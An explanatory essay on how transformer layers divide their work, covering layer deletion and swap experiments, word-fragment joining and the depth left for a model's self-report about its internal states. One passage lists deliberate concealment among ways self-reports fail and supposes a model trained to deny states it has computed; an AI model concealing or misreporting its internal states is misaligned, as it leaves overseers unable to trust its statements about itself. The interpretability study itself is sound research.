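# Stages of inference in transformers and the layers left for self-report

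## How a transformer's layers produce a word, and where self-report fits in

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models, including ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in a text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. The computation runs through a fixed number of layers, one after another, regardless of how hard the question is. OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, released in 2019, has 12 layers, and GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96.

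Researchers who study the inside of these networks suspect that layers at different depths do different work. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed four stages, from joining word fragments to sharpening the final prediction. Such a division would affect what a model can say about itself. Users ask language models whether they are sure of an answer, what they took into account, or whether something in the prompt swayed them. Such a question concerns a state inside the network that may form only partway through the layers. If so, only the layers after that point can register the state and put it into words in that run.

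### From tokens to a word

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare one such as "photoperiodism" may be split into several. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. It keeps one vector for each token position, and every layer adds to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel through which all layers exchange information, but which does no processing of its own.

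A layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Each adds its output to the residual stream, so that

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention + MLP

where h(l) is the residual stream after layer l and h(0) is the vector of the bare token. In most models the attention part works from h(l), and the MLP works from h(l) plus whatever attention has just added. Applying the rule over and over shows that the final vector h(L), in a model with L layers, is the starting vector plus everything that the attention parts and MLPs have contributed on the way.

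Attention moves information between positions through several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream at each position, called the query, the key and the value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key of that position and of every earlier one, divides the results by the square root of the number of entries in each key, and converts them into weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A pronoun's position can thus take in information about the name the pronoun refers to.

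The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it, applies a simple nonlinear function (the original transformer sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix that brings it back to the stream's size. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts, while attention mostly routes and combines information.

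After the last layer the network normalises the vector, which means that it rescales the numbers to a standard range, and multiplies it by a final matrix W_U, the unembedding. This gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the scores become probabilities:

output = softmax(W_U norm(h(L)))

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 percent. A forward pass is one run of the network from input tokens to this distribution. A sampling procedure then picks a token and appends it to the text, and the network runs again to produce the next one.

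If a transformer had no layers, the token's vector would go straight to the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues point out that the best such a model could do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Everything that depends on context therefore has to come from the layers.

Two properties of this design matter for self-report. The first is that information stays in the residual stream until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative, so something written at layer 40 can still be there at layer 60. But the stream has limited room. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads delete what other layers have written, perhaps to free up space.

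The other property is that layers run in order. Each layer can use only what lower layers have already added, so within a forward pass nothing computed at layer 40 can influence layer 39. When processing later tokens, the model can also use attention inputs stored from earlier tokens, known as the key-value cache, but that information too enters at a particular layer and passes only to higher ones.

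### Reading the layers in between

Only the last residual-stream vector has to be in a form the unembedding can decode, but in 2020 a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, applied the unembedding to earlier ones too. The technique, called the logit lens, replaces h(L) in the output formula with h(l) from an intermediate layer. The result is the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing. Doing this at every layer gives a trajectory of predictions, which shows the depth at which a given token first becomes a leading candidate and whether it remains one.

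Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, note that the logit lens treats all layers as if they used the same coordinates. A middle layer may hold information in a form that the unembedding turns into gibberish, so an unreadable result is poor evidence that the layer holds no information. A variant called the tuned lens adds a small learned correction at each layer, but training that correction to reproduce the model's final output can hide the intermediate steps that a researcher wanted to see.

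A probe is a simple classifier that doesn't use the model's vocabulary. To train one, a researcher runs the model on many labelled examples, records the residual stream at one layer, and trains the classifier to predict the labels from the recorded vectors. Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences, one about a river and one about a robbery. If the probe does well on new examples, the property can be decoded from that layer. Careful researchers also train the same classifier on random labels, because a flexible enough classifier can score well by memorising, and count only the accuracy above that baseline.

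A successful probe does not establish whether the model uses the property. The researcher adds the classifier, and no layer of the network has to perform the same operation. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observed that early work had largely assumed that models used the properties probes found.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) give a small example of this gap in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where the task is to close the most recently opened bracket with one of the right type. Probes could recover the nesting depth at each position fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task. Yet when the researchers erased the directions that the depth probe relied on, accuracy on those versions did not fall. Blocking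 just the attention link from the closing bracket to its opening partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a randomly chosen link.

The network may still use the depth signal. Further interventions by Sharma and colleagues indicated that depth and distance information helps to compute where attention goes, and a network can also hold a second copy of what an experimenter erases. The safe reading is that the probe found real information, but the answer did not depend on that information in the place where the probe found it. These networks are tiny, but the same problem appears with a truthfulness probe on a language model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke such a probe down into finer features and found that how closely a feature aligned with the probe's weights was a poor guide to whether it drove the model's behaviour. Features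 chosen by both alignment and activity flipped that behaviour nearly three times as often as those chosen by alignment alone.

A network can use an internal state without being able to report it. The bracket network uses the link to the opening bracket but cannot report it, because its vocabulary contains little besides brackets. A language model has the words, but it also needs some route by which the state can affect its answer to a question about that state. This role is different from the state's role in ordinary processing.

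### What counts as a self-report

Language models produce fluent accounts of their inner lives whether or not any route exists from their internal states to what they say. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Among other steps, Gemini reported reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. The obvious explanation is that its training data contain many descriptions of how people write poems.

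Comșa and Shanahan therefore propose a causal test. A statement is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and if a causal process links that state to the statement. They think one of their cases passes. It involves sampling temperature, a setting that divides the scores before the softmax and so controls how random the choice of token is. At a temperature of 2, the three probabilities from the earlier example flatten to roughly 55, 33 and 12 percent. They asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its own temperature was high or low. At a low setting it wrote a plain factual sentence and answered "low"; at a high one it wrote something wild and answered "high". The temperature affected the verdict through the sentence, which provides the causal link the test requires.

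In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reject this as too permissive. Suppose someone takes a sleeper's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The sleeper can correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer. Song and colleagues count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same or less computation. In their experiments with four models from OpenAI and Google, asking for a "crazy" sentence led the models to report a high sampling temperature almost regardless of the true setting. The models also judged their own temperature no better than that of other models.

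The objection is even stronger for questions about depth, because temperature acts after the last layer, so no layer in that pass can register it. Information about the temperature can reach the model only through text it has already written, which it processes in a new pass from the first layer. Self-report here therefore means only a statement that is causally connected to the state it describes through the network's layers, not through its earlier output, so that a different state would have led to a different statement. This definition leaves aside whether the model experiences anything.

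A state can cause an accurate report of itself whether or not the model recognises that it is in that state. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, imagines an experimenter who stimulates a model to make it more likely to say "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as anyone would in reply to that question, and the stimulation then leads it to add "love". The sentence is true and the state caused it, but the network need not have represented the fact that it was in that state.

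Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, suggests separating self-report from merely letting a state's content through to the output by asking the model whether it notices any unexpected thought. A push towards "love" does not by itself favour "yes" over "no". To answer correctly, the network has to derive at least that the state is there or that it is out of place, and use that to choose between the two words. This seems to take more computation than letting the content through, and so perhaps more layers. Experimenters often create the state themselves by adding a vector for a known concept to the residual stream (concept injection), so that the text contains no clue from which the model could guess.

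### Twenty layers out of sixty

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied a 64-layer version of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Suppose a user is discussing tax with a model of similar size, with 60 layers, and asks whether anything unrelated to the conversation is on its mind. The next word is to be "yes" or "no". While the model processes the last token of the question, a state forms at layer 40, say a representation of the sea. The network then has 20 layers left, 41 to 60, in which to detect the state, relate it to the question and raise the score of "yes" above that of "no".

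A state's remaining depth is the number of layers above the one where it first becomes usable, which is 20 in this example. A probe might detect traces of the sea at layer 30, but if later layers couldn't use those traces until layer 40, counting from layer 30 would overstate how many layers the model has left to work with.

Accurate self-report depends on more than the number of layers left. Those layers must also be able to do what the report requires. Twenty layers may be plenty for one operation and useless for another, and the top ones may already be preparing the next word. Training can also affect the answer. A network might compute by layer 55 that "yes" is correct and still answer "no" because its developers trained it on conversations in which an AI system denies having thoughts.

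Song and colleagues argue that a model able to introspect would be a powerful tool for assessing its own behaviour and safety, and that a model unable to do so would limit how far anyone could trust its statements about itself. Barez and colleagues list several ways such statements go wrong, including invented explanations, answers that change with the wording of the question, and deliberate concealment. A statement could also be wrong because the relevant state forms in too late a layer for the answer to reflect it, even if the model conceals nothing. Training the model to be more candid would not help within that pass unless it also made the state form in an earlier layer. Letting the model answer over several tokens might help. If training blocks the report instead, the missing answer should already be present in the middle layers, where a suitable lens or probe could find it.

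## What deleting and swapping layers shows

The most direct way to find out what a layer contributes is to run the network without it. In a layer deletion, also called zero ablation, the layer's attention and MLP add nothing to the residual stream, which continues unchanged to the next layer. In a layer swap, two adjacent layers run in reverse order. Lad and colleagues tried both at every depth in a range of language models, and their four-stage proposal started from the pattern of damage they found.

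They worked with 16 models from five families: OpenAI's GPT-2, Microsoft's Phi, Meta's Llama 3.2, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and Pythia, which the non-profit EleutherAI built for research. The models have between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and between 12 and 48 layers. All are far smaller than current commercial systems. The researchers tested them on a million tokens of random sequences from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, papers and computer code. They did not retrain the models after an intervention, so the remaining layers could not adapt.

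### A swap and its matching deletion

Take a network of five layers that normally run in the order 1-2-3-4-5. A swap at layer 3 gives 1-2-4-3-5, and the matching deletion gives 1-2-4-5. Let x be the residual stream after layer 2, and let f3 and f4 stand for what layers 3 and 4 add, given the stream they receive. Layer 5 then starts from one of three vectors:

- normal order: x + f3(x) + f4(x + f3(x))
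- swap: x + f4(x) + f3(x + f4(x))
- deletion: x + f4(x)

Deleting layer 3 and swapping it with layer 4 both make layer 4 run without layer 3's output. In the swapped network, layer 3 still contributes, but it runs later and on a different input. If the swap does less harm than the deletion, layer 3's output is useful even when layer 4 cannot build on it. If the swap does no harm, neither layer needed the other's output for the predictions tested.

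Lad and colleagues measured the harm in several ways. KL divergence captures how far the altered model's probabilities depart from the original ones:

KL = Σ p ln(p / q)

Here p is a token's probability in the original model, q is its probability in the altered one, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if the probabilities are unchanged. Suppose deleting a layer flattened the three probabilities from the earlier example, 70.5, 26 and 3.5 percent, to 55, 33 and 12 percent. The KL divergence would be about 0.07, but the first token would still be the most likely. The prediction would therefore count as unchanged in top-1 agreement, the share of positions where both versions of the model rank the same token first.

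The researchers reported these two measures for the four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They also ran three standard benchmarks on all 16 models: HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene; ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions; and LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage.

### Fragile ends and a tolerant middle

Most layers could be deleted or swapped, at least one at a time, and the models still kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top-1 predictions. That range evidently excludes the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model, regardless of size or family. The damaged models made high-entropy predictions, spreading their probability thinly over many tokens instead of getting stuck on one. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, although the GPT-2 models largely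 kept their predictions. Benchmark scores followed the same pattern.

Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is more like an extension of the embedding than a normal layer. The embedding turns a token into its starting vector, and on this view the first layer converts that vector into the form that the later layers were trained to use. Without the first layer, every later layer would receive input unlike any it received in training.

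Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them, as other researchers had already found in transformers that process images. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the operations commute, meaning their order does not matter, but add that confirming this would take further experiments.

They also checked what a moved layer writes to the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, they compared outputs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Moved layers mostly still added much the same content as before. In the lower half of the network, a moved MLP's output was more similar to the usual output of the layer it replaced than to its own usual output, which suggests that neighbouring MLPs there do overlapping work. The similarity fell sharply about halfway up, and the MLPs above that point looked more specialised.

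### From blocks of layers to four stages

The researchers then asked which layers represent text in similar ways, using a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). For a batch of texts, one records the residual stream at the last token of each text, at two different layers. For each layer one then builds a table of how similar every text's vector is to every other's, and centres it so that the average is zero. If the two tables are K and M, then

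CKA = ⟨K, M⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖M‖)

where the top line multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides by their sizes. A value of 1 means that both layers arrange the texts in the same pattern, even if they use different coordinates to do it. Lad and colleagues used a version of this formula that corrects for small samples. In GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B and other models, the layers fell into blocks: neighbours within a block were much alike, and similarity dropped from one block to the next. If every layer had simply nudged the representation a little further in a steady drift, no blocks would have appeared.

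From this structure, the deletion results and several other kinds of evidence, Lad and colleagues put together a hypothesis of four stages.

| Stage | Rough position | Proposed function | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Joins word fragments and nearby words into whole words and entities | Deleting or swapping layers is catastrophic; attention does much of the work |
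| Feature building | Up to about the midpoint | Builds features of meaning that depend on context | Probes become more accurate, while the logit lens reveals little progress towards the next token |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the midpoint | Many components jointly turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens appear; the distribution begins to narrow |
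| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Removes features and candidates that add noise | Neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens appear; the distribution narrows further and MLP outputs grow |

The original name of the second stage is "feature engineering". In its NeurIPS 2025 version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* calls the fourth stage "residual calibration" and describes the whole account as a hypothesis. The preprint's abstract called it a "framework".

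Deleting or swapping layers does the most damage near the beginning of a model and, in some models, near the end, while the middle layers tolerate it. These experiments alone cannot separate feature building from prediction ensembling, because both stages lie in the tolerant middle. The evidence for that boundary comes from the change in similarity halfway through the layers and from probes, lenses and counts of neuron types.

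Lad and colleagues also warn that the boundaries are approximate and that one layer may take part in several stages. The table describes averages over many tokens, and individual tokens may follow different paths. The network might still need to join the last fragment of a rare word such as "photoperiodism" to the others at a depth where it has finished that work for a common word. The table therefore doesn't show how many of the 20 remaining layers in the imagined 60-layer model are still free for new work.

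### Removing half the network

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made larger changes in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, again without retraining. Working mainly with Meta's Llama 2, they skipped, reversed or shuffled whole runs of middle layers. They also ran these layers in parallel, giving each the same input and averaging their outputs. On most tasks, performance declined gradually as they changed more layers. Reversing or shuffling the layers did less harm than skipping them, so layers evidently still contributed something useful when their input came from a different layer than usual.

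When Sun and colleagues replaced the middle layers with copies of the single layer at the centre, performance soon fell to the level of guessing, a much worse result than any other change produced. The replacement should have made little difference if the middle layers were interchangeable. They conclude that the middle layers represent information in a common way but perform different operations on it.

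Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, wanted to know how many layers a model could lose for good. They worked with models of up to 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. To choose which layers to cut, they compared the residual stream entering a block of layers with the stream leaving it:

d = (1/π) arccos(cosine similarity)

The distance d is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are perpendicular. For each block size, they removed the block with the smallest distance, since it changed the direction of the stream least. They then "healed" the shortened model by lightly retraining it on at most 328 million tokens of web text.

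Their main test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects on which guessing scores 25 percent. The Llama 2 models kept most of their accuracy until 45 to 55 percent of the layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to chance. The drop came at about 35 percent for Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, 25 percent for Microsoft's Phi-2 and 20 percent for the Qwen models. The layers that could be removed without this drop were mostly deep ones, but the very last layer had to be kept.

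The models' error in predicting the next token of ordinary web text rose steadily with every cut, even in the range where MMLU scores barely moved. The missing layers had been doing something that MMLU did not measure. Healing adjusts the layers that remain, so a good score afterwards shows only that a shorter network can do the task. The original full-depth network may still have used the missing layers.

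### Arithmetic breaks before recall

Gromov and colleagues looked for tasks that even light pruning would harm. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 got worse with any amount of pruning. MMLU scores held up even when the model had to write out its reasoning before answering, so the length of the answer did not seem to be the cause. Sun and colleagues had found a similar contrast when they ran middle layers in parallel. Scores fell steeply on GSM8K but gradually on every other benchmark they tried.

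HellaSwag is harder to classify. Gromov and colleagues treat it as a reasoning task and saw performance on it decline immediately, whereas Sun and colleagues list it among the tasks for which layer order matters less. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and found that only the early ones mattered much for HellaSwag. The results may differ partly because Gromov and colleagues removed whole blocks of layers rather than single layers. Either way, the label "reasoning" is too loose to predict on which tasks performance will drop when layers are deleted or reordered.

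Deleting single layers gives the clearest comparison between arithmetic and recall. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Removing one critical layer cut accuracy on maths problems by 60 to 80 percent. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the worst single deletion cut accuracy by 10 to 30 percent. The critical layers were layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. Qwen still wrote fluent text without layer 23, so someone who judged it by its prose could have missed the damage.

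Nepal and colleagues also tested versions of each model that had been trained further, with methods including instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. The same layers remained critical. For mathematics, later training therefore seems to refine a computation that stays in the layers where it formed during pretraining. This may not be true of a model's reports about itself, which later training may affect more directly.

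Deleting layers might hurt maths problems more simply because their solutions have many steps. If a damaged model got each step right 95 percent of the time, it would get ten in a row right only about 60 percent of the time. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation with prompts such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", checking whether the correct digit received the highest score as the first token of the answer. Over 200 such problems, deleting a layer near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B substantially lowered accuracy, so the failure can appear within a single forward pass. In longer solutions, the same weakness leads to arithmetic errors such as 32 × 6 = 364.

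This is the most relevant of these results for self-report, because the question about remaining depth also concerns one forward pass and one word. Even a one-word answer can change when one layer is removed, if the word depends on a particular computation.

Shrestha and colleagues found a comparable weakness in computer code. Deleting layer 23 of Qwen 2.5 7B led to many more mismatched brackets, but summaries of news articles mostly survived single deletions. Retraining only partly restored arithmetic. After they removed a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's layers, its GSM8K score fell from 79.3 to 0.9 percent, and full retraining on similar problems raised it to at most 51.5 percent. They also tested a publicly available version of the model with half its layers removed, which had then been retrained on about 94 billion tokens. It still had large deficits in simple arithmetic, although it differs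 from their own models in too many ways for a clean comparison.

Which layers seem necessary also depends on how the answers are scored. Song, Wang and colleagues ran the same MMLU questions on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B under different scoring rules. When they compared the model's probabilities for the listed options, only deletions in the first few layers seriously hurt performance. When the model had to generate its answer freely, deletions in the middle and deep layers also lowered performance substantially. Using only the first rule would therefore have made most of the network seem unnecessary.

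Recall can also depend heavily on particular layers. In another of their tests, Llama 3.1 8B had to look up the value for a given key. Deleting one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while deleting a later layer made almost no difference. Long chains of reasoning fail differently. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that models missing only one or two layers often found a promising step, then got stuck in loops, rechecking the same invalid cases. So arithmetic does tend to break sooner than factual recall when a middle or deep layer is deleted, but which layers matter varies with the model and the task.

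### Why a network can survive the loss of a layer

Lad and colleagues suspect that the residual stream is a large part of the explanation. Since layers only add to the stream, information can also bypass any of them. If we picture each route through the network as either passing through or bypassing each layer, a model with 24 layers has 2^24 routes, or about 16.8 million. Deleting one layer removes half of them. A network without these bypasses has only one route, and deleting any layer breaks it.

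Research on image networks supports this picture. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) cites earlier findings that networks with such bypasses tolerate the deletion of layers, while comparable networks without them do not. The paper also reports the effects of deleting one layer at a time from a transformer. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely worsened the model's predictions of text.

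Bypasses alone are not enough for a model to tolerate a deletion, because deleting a layer also changes the input to every later layer. Gromov and colleagues point out that this should be very damaging unless the stream changes only slowly from one layer to the next, in which case the next layer's input is nearly the same as it would have been without the deletion. Their argument also explains why early deletions tend to be worse, since the resulting error passes through more layers.

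Redundancy also helps. Suppose three layers each add 2 to the score of the right next token, giving it 6, and its only serious rival has 3. Deleting one of those layers leaves 4 against 3. The right token still comes first, so top-1 agreement would not change, even though the token's probability against that rival falls from 95 to 73 percent.

In self-repair, later layers change their own contributions, which offsets the damage. If one of the two remaining layers now added 3 instead of 2, the score would return to 5. Lad and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this happens in language models. They hypothesize that redundant routes and self-repair explain their results, but their experiments do not measure how much each contributes.

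### Removable does not mean unused

A layer may normally do a lot even if deleting it does little harm. Deletion measures how well the network performs without the layer, and self-repair is one reason the measured loss can be much smaller than the layer's normal contribution. In the last example, the deleted layer had supplied 2 points of the score, but an experimenter would see a loss of only 1.

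Averaging can also hide a layer's work. Lad and colleagues averaged over a million tokens, most of which are probably easy to predict, so a layer that matters for one token in a hundred would barely change the average. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) used the maximum instead, because some deep layers might do important work only rarely. Working mainly with the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and a few problems from GSM8K, they skipped one layer at a time and recorded the largest change this caused in what each later layer added to the residual stream.

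Csordás and colleagues also found that skipping a layer in the upper half had little effect on what the layers above it contributed, but changed the current token's prediction about as much as skipping a layer in the lower half. They conclude that the upper layers do important work largely independently of one another. This fits the swap results, since layers that don't rely on each other's output can change places. It also means that researchers who measure only a layer's influence on later layers can miss its effect on which word comes out.

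The upper layers can evidently change the answer, so a state that forms at layer 40 of 60 can still affect a self-report. But if those layers mostly work in parallel, the remaining 20 may not provide 20 successive steps. A report that needs several steps, each building on the one before, could therefore lack enough usable depth even with many layers left. Applying the finding to self-report is an extrapolation, because Csordás and colleagues studied maths problems and questions that chain several facts together.

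None of these studies measured self-report. Hardly any tokens in the Pile answer a question about the internal state of the model processing them. If 100 of the million test tokens did, a deletion that ruined all of those answers would lower top-1 agreement by only 0.01 percentage points. The benchmarks would not detect the damage either, because their questions cover science, everyday scenes, facts and sums. A layer could therefore look dispensable in all of these experiments and still be necessary for accurate self-report.

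The arithmetic results give some reason to expect such fragility, because detecting an unexpected state takes a computation of its own, as combining three numbers does. But many layers might detect the state redundantly, and the report could then be as robust as factual recall. To settle this, researchers would have to inject a concept, delete one layer at a time, and check whether the answer still depended on the injected concept.

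## The early layers: how words and internal states form

The lower layers must join fragments into words and build features of meaning from those words before a state can become usable for a self-report. For instance, a model cannot represent whether it has information about a named person until it has combined the parts of the name.

### Joining the fragments of a word

Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", as *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) points out. None of these pieces means north or east. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so "astern" is the first with access to all four pieces, and the model has to combine them into a word there.

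Attention in the early layers is suited to joining word fragments. Lad and colleagues found that early layers give a larger share of their attention to the five preceding tokens than later layers do. Some heads, such as head 5 in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, specialise in joining fragments. The Pythia models run attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, so the first MLP receives information only about the current token, and no MLP can combine two fragments before the second layer.

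*From Tokens to Words* (2024) tests whether the vector of a word's last fragment comes to represent the whole word. The researchers took that vector from one layer and inserted it, in place of the word, into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word twice. If the model wrote out the complete word, the vector must have contained it. This failed at every layer for 22.6 percent of multi-token words. The model may never have treated those words as units, although the method could also have missed some. Where it worked, the word appeared in the MLPs' contributions before the residual stream, which suggests that the MLPs supply it.

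*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* found that, in the early layers of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the last position of a multi-token word or name loses information about the individual tokens.

### What joining costs in layers

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the process more closely by splitting words that normally form a single token. They then compared the vector at the last fragment with the vector the same model computes for the intact word. Their score, canonicity, is the cosine similarity of the two vectors in the second-to-last layer. In Llama 2 7B, "po|or" scores 0.91 and "err|or" only 0.48.

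The model's predictions are less sensible when a split has a low score. After "ad|vanced" it predicts reasonable continuations such as "technology", but after "advance|d" it predicts "raft" and "iet", evidently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". In the highest-scoring fifth of splits, the model's top prediction matched the one for the intact word 78 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent in the lowest-scoring fifth.

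To find the layers responsible, Busigin and Pinter used activation patching, which copies the output of one component from one run of the model into another. "Po|or" and "err|or" end in the same fragment, so any difference at that position must have come from the first fragment through attention. The researchers copied the attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run and checked whether the result now resembled "poor". They number layers from zero, and the most effective place was their Layer 1, the second of the model's 32 layers. Over thousands of such pairs, similarity to the copied word rose from 0.44 to 0.69, while a successful split scored 0.91:

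gap closed = (0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44) ≈ 53%

The same intervention on ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed about 6 percent of the gap, so the effect is largely specific to joining fragments.

Pairs such as "fo|lder" and "fo|od" isolate the MLP's role because they share the first fragment and differ in the second. Copying the attention output between these runs closed only 1 percent of the gap, but copying the MLP output in the same layer closed 53 percent. Attention thus passes on which fragment came before, and the MLP combines that with the fragment at its own position. The three most important attention heads write vectors that point only slightly towards the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.05.

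Longer words need a few more layers. Busigin and Pinter measured the layer at which the last position's residual stream carries enough information to close 80 percent of the gap. In Llama 2 7B, this was Layer 2 for words split into two fragments and Layer 6 for words split into six. Each middle fragment takes in information about the first one and makes it available to the next position about a layer later.

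Across twelve models, the number of layers needed depended mainly on how the model encodes word order. Models with rotary encoding needed 1 to 5 layers. They rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, so that attention scores reflect the distance between two tokens. Models with learned absolute positions, which add a separate learned vector for each position, needed 5 to 10 layers for words in two fragments and more for longer ones. BLOOM, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance (a method called ALiBi), fell in between.

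| Model | Total layers | Position encoding | Layer reached, two fragments | Layer reached, four fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | Rotary | 2 | 5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | Rotary | 3 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | 30 | ALiBi | 5 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | 32 | Learned absolute | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | Learned absolute | 7 | 17 |

Model size, depth, tokenizer and training data did not match this split. Busigin and Pinter suggest, but have not tested, that rotary heads can pick out the previous token in one step, while the other models must first compute relative position from absolute positions.

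A probe can predict early on whether the joining will succeed. Busigin and Pinter fitted one to the residual stream of Llama 2 7B after Layer 2. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, was 0.94 on isolated words and 0.97 on words in sentences. Guessing would give 0.5. They made the task easier by keeping only the top and bottom fifths of the splits, which left out the doubtful cases in between.

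The method also needs a single-token version of each word for comparison, so it can't directly test rare words such as "photoperiodism" or most unusual names, which have no such version. The model may take longer to join the tokens of these words, or may never join them.

Joining word fragments probably has little effect on how many layers the imagined 60-layer model has left for self-report. If the model uses rotary encoding, it will have joined most words of the question within the first several layers, long before a state forms at layer 40, so this work uses none of the 20 layers that remain. In an older design such as GPT-2 XL, joining a word split into four fragments can take more than a third of the network's layers, and any state that depends on the word's meaning forms correspondingly late.

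### What the weights show without running the model

Heads that join fragments leave a trace in the model's weights. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, analysed the first attention layer of GPT-2 without giving it any text. In GPT-2 the starting vector at each position is a token vector e plus a position vector p. Leaving out the normalisation, the score that decides how much the current token i attends to an earlier token j is

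score = (e_i + p_i) W (e_j + p_j) + b (e_j + p_j)

where W and b come from the head's query and key weights. Multiplying this out gives six terms. One of them, e_i W e_j, compares the two tokens regardless of where they stand, so it can be calculated for any pair in the vocabulary.

When the current token is "iens", this term is largest for "sap" in two of the heads, forming "sapiens". For "tarian" it is largest for "Liber", and for "Jackson" one head ranks "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" near the top. That head separated tokens that belong together from other combinations with an average AUROC of 0.88, while several of the twelve heads did no better than chance. The terms that contain only positions give more weight to nearby tokens, whatever those tokens are. Together, these terms direct attention to fragments that are both close and related, which agrees with the local attention that Lad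 and colleagues measured in running models.

The weights show where the first layer attends, but not when the word is complete. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family, the residual stream after the second layer closes only 2.3 percent of Busigin and Pinter's gap. The heads may attend to the right fragment almost at once, but most of the joining may still happen in later layers.

### Features form before a prediction does

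Once the network has put the words together, it can work out what they mean in context. The clearest evidence for this feature-building stage comes from the "bank" probe, which uses sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context dataset. In every model family and size that Lad and colleagues tested, the probe's accuracy rose gradually through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then declined.

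The logit lens gives a very different picture of the same layers. Lad and colleagues applied it after every layer and computed the entropy of the resulting prediction and its KL divergence from the final one, which is low when the two predictions are similar. Neither measure showed much progress in the first half of the network. The paper's graph shows the divergence declining only from about the middle, so one passage in the revised paper that calls it "low" in the early layers looks like a slip for "high".

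At the depth where the probe performs best, the model's output still looks uncertain. The lens may exaggerate this because it has trouble with middle layers, but Lad and colleagues cite earlier work in which directly changing the features for a text's sentiment or truth had the most effect in these same layers.

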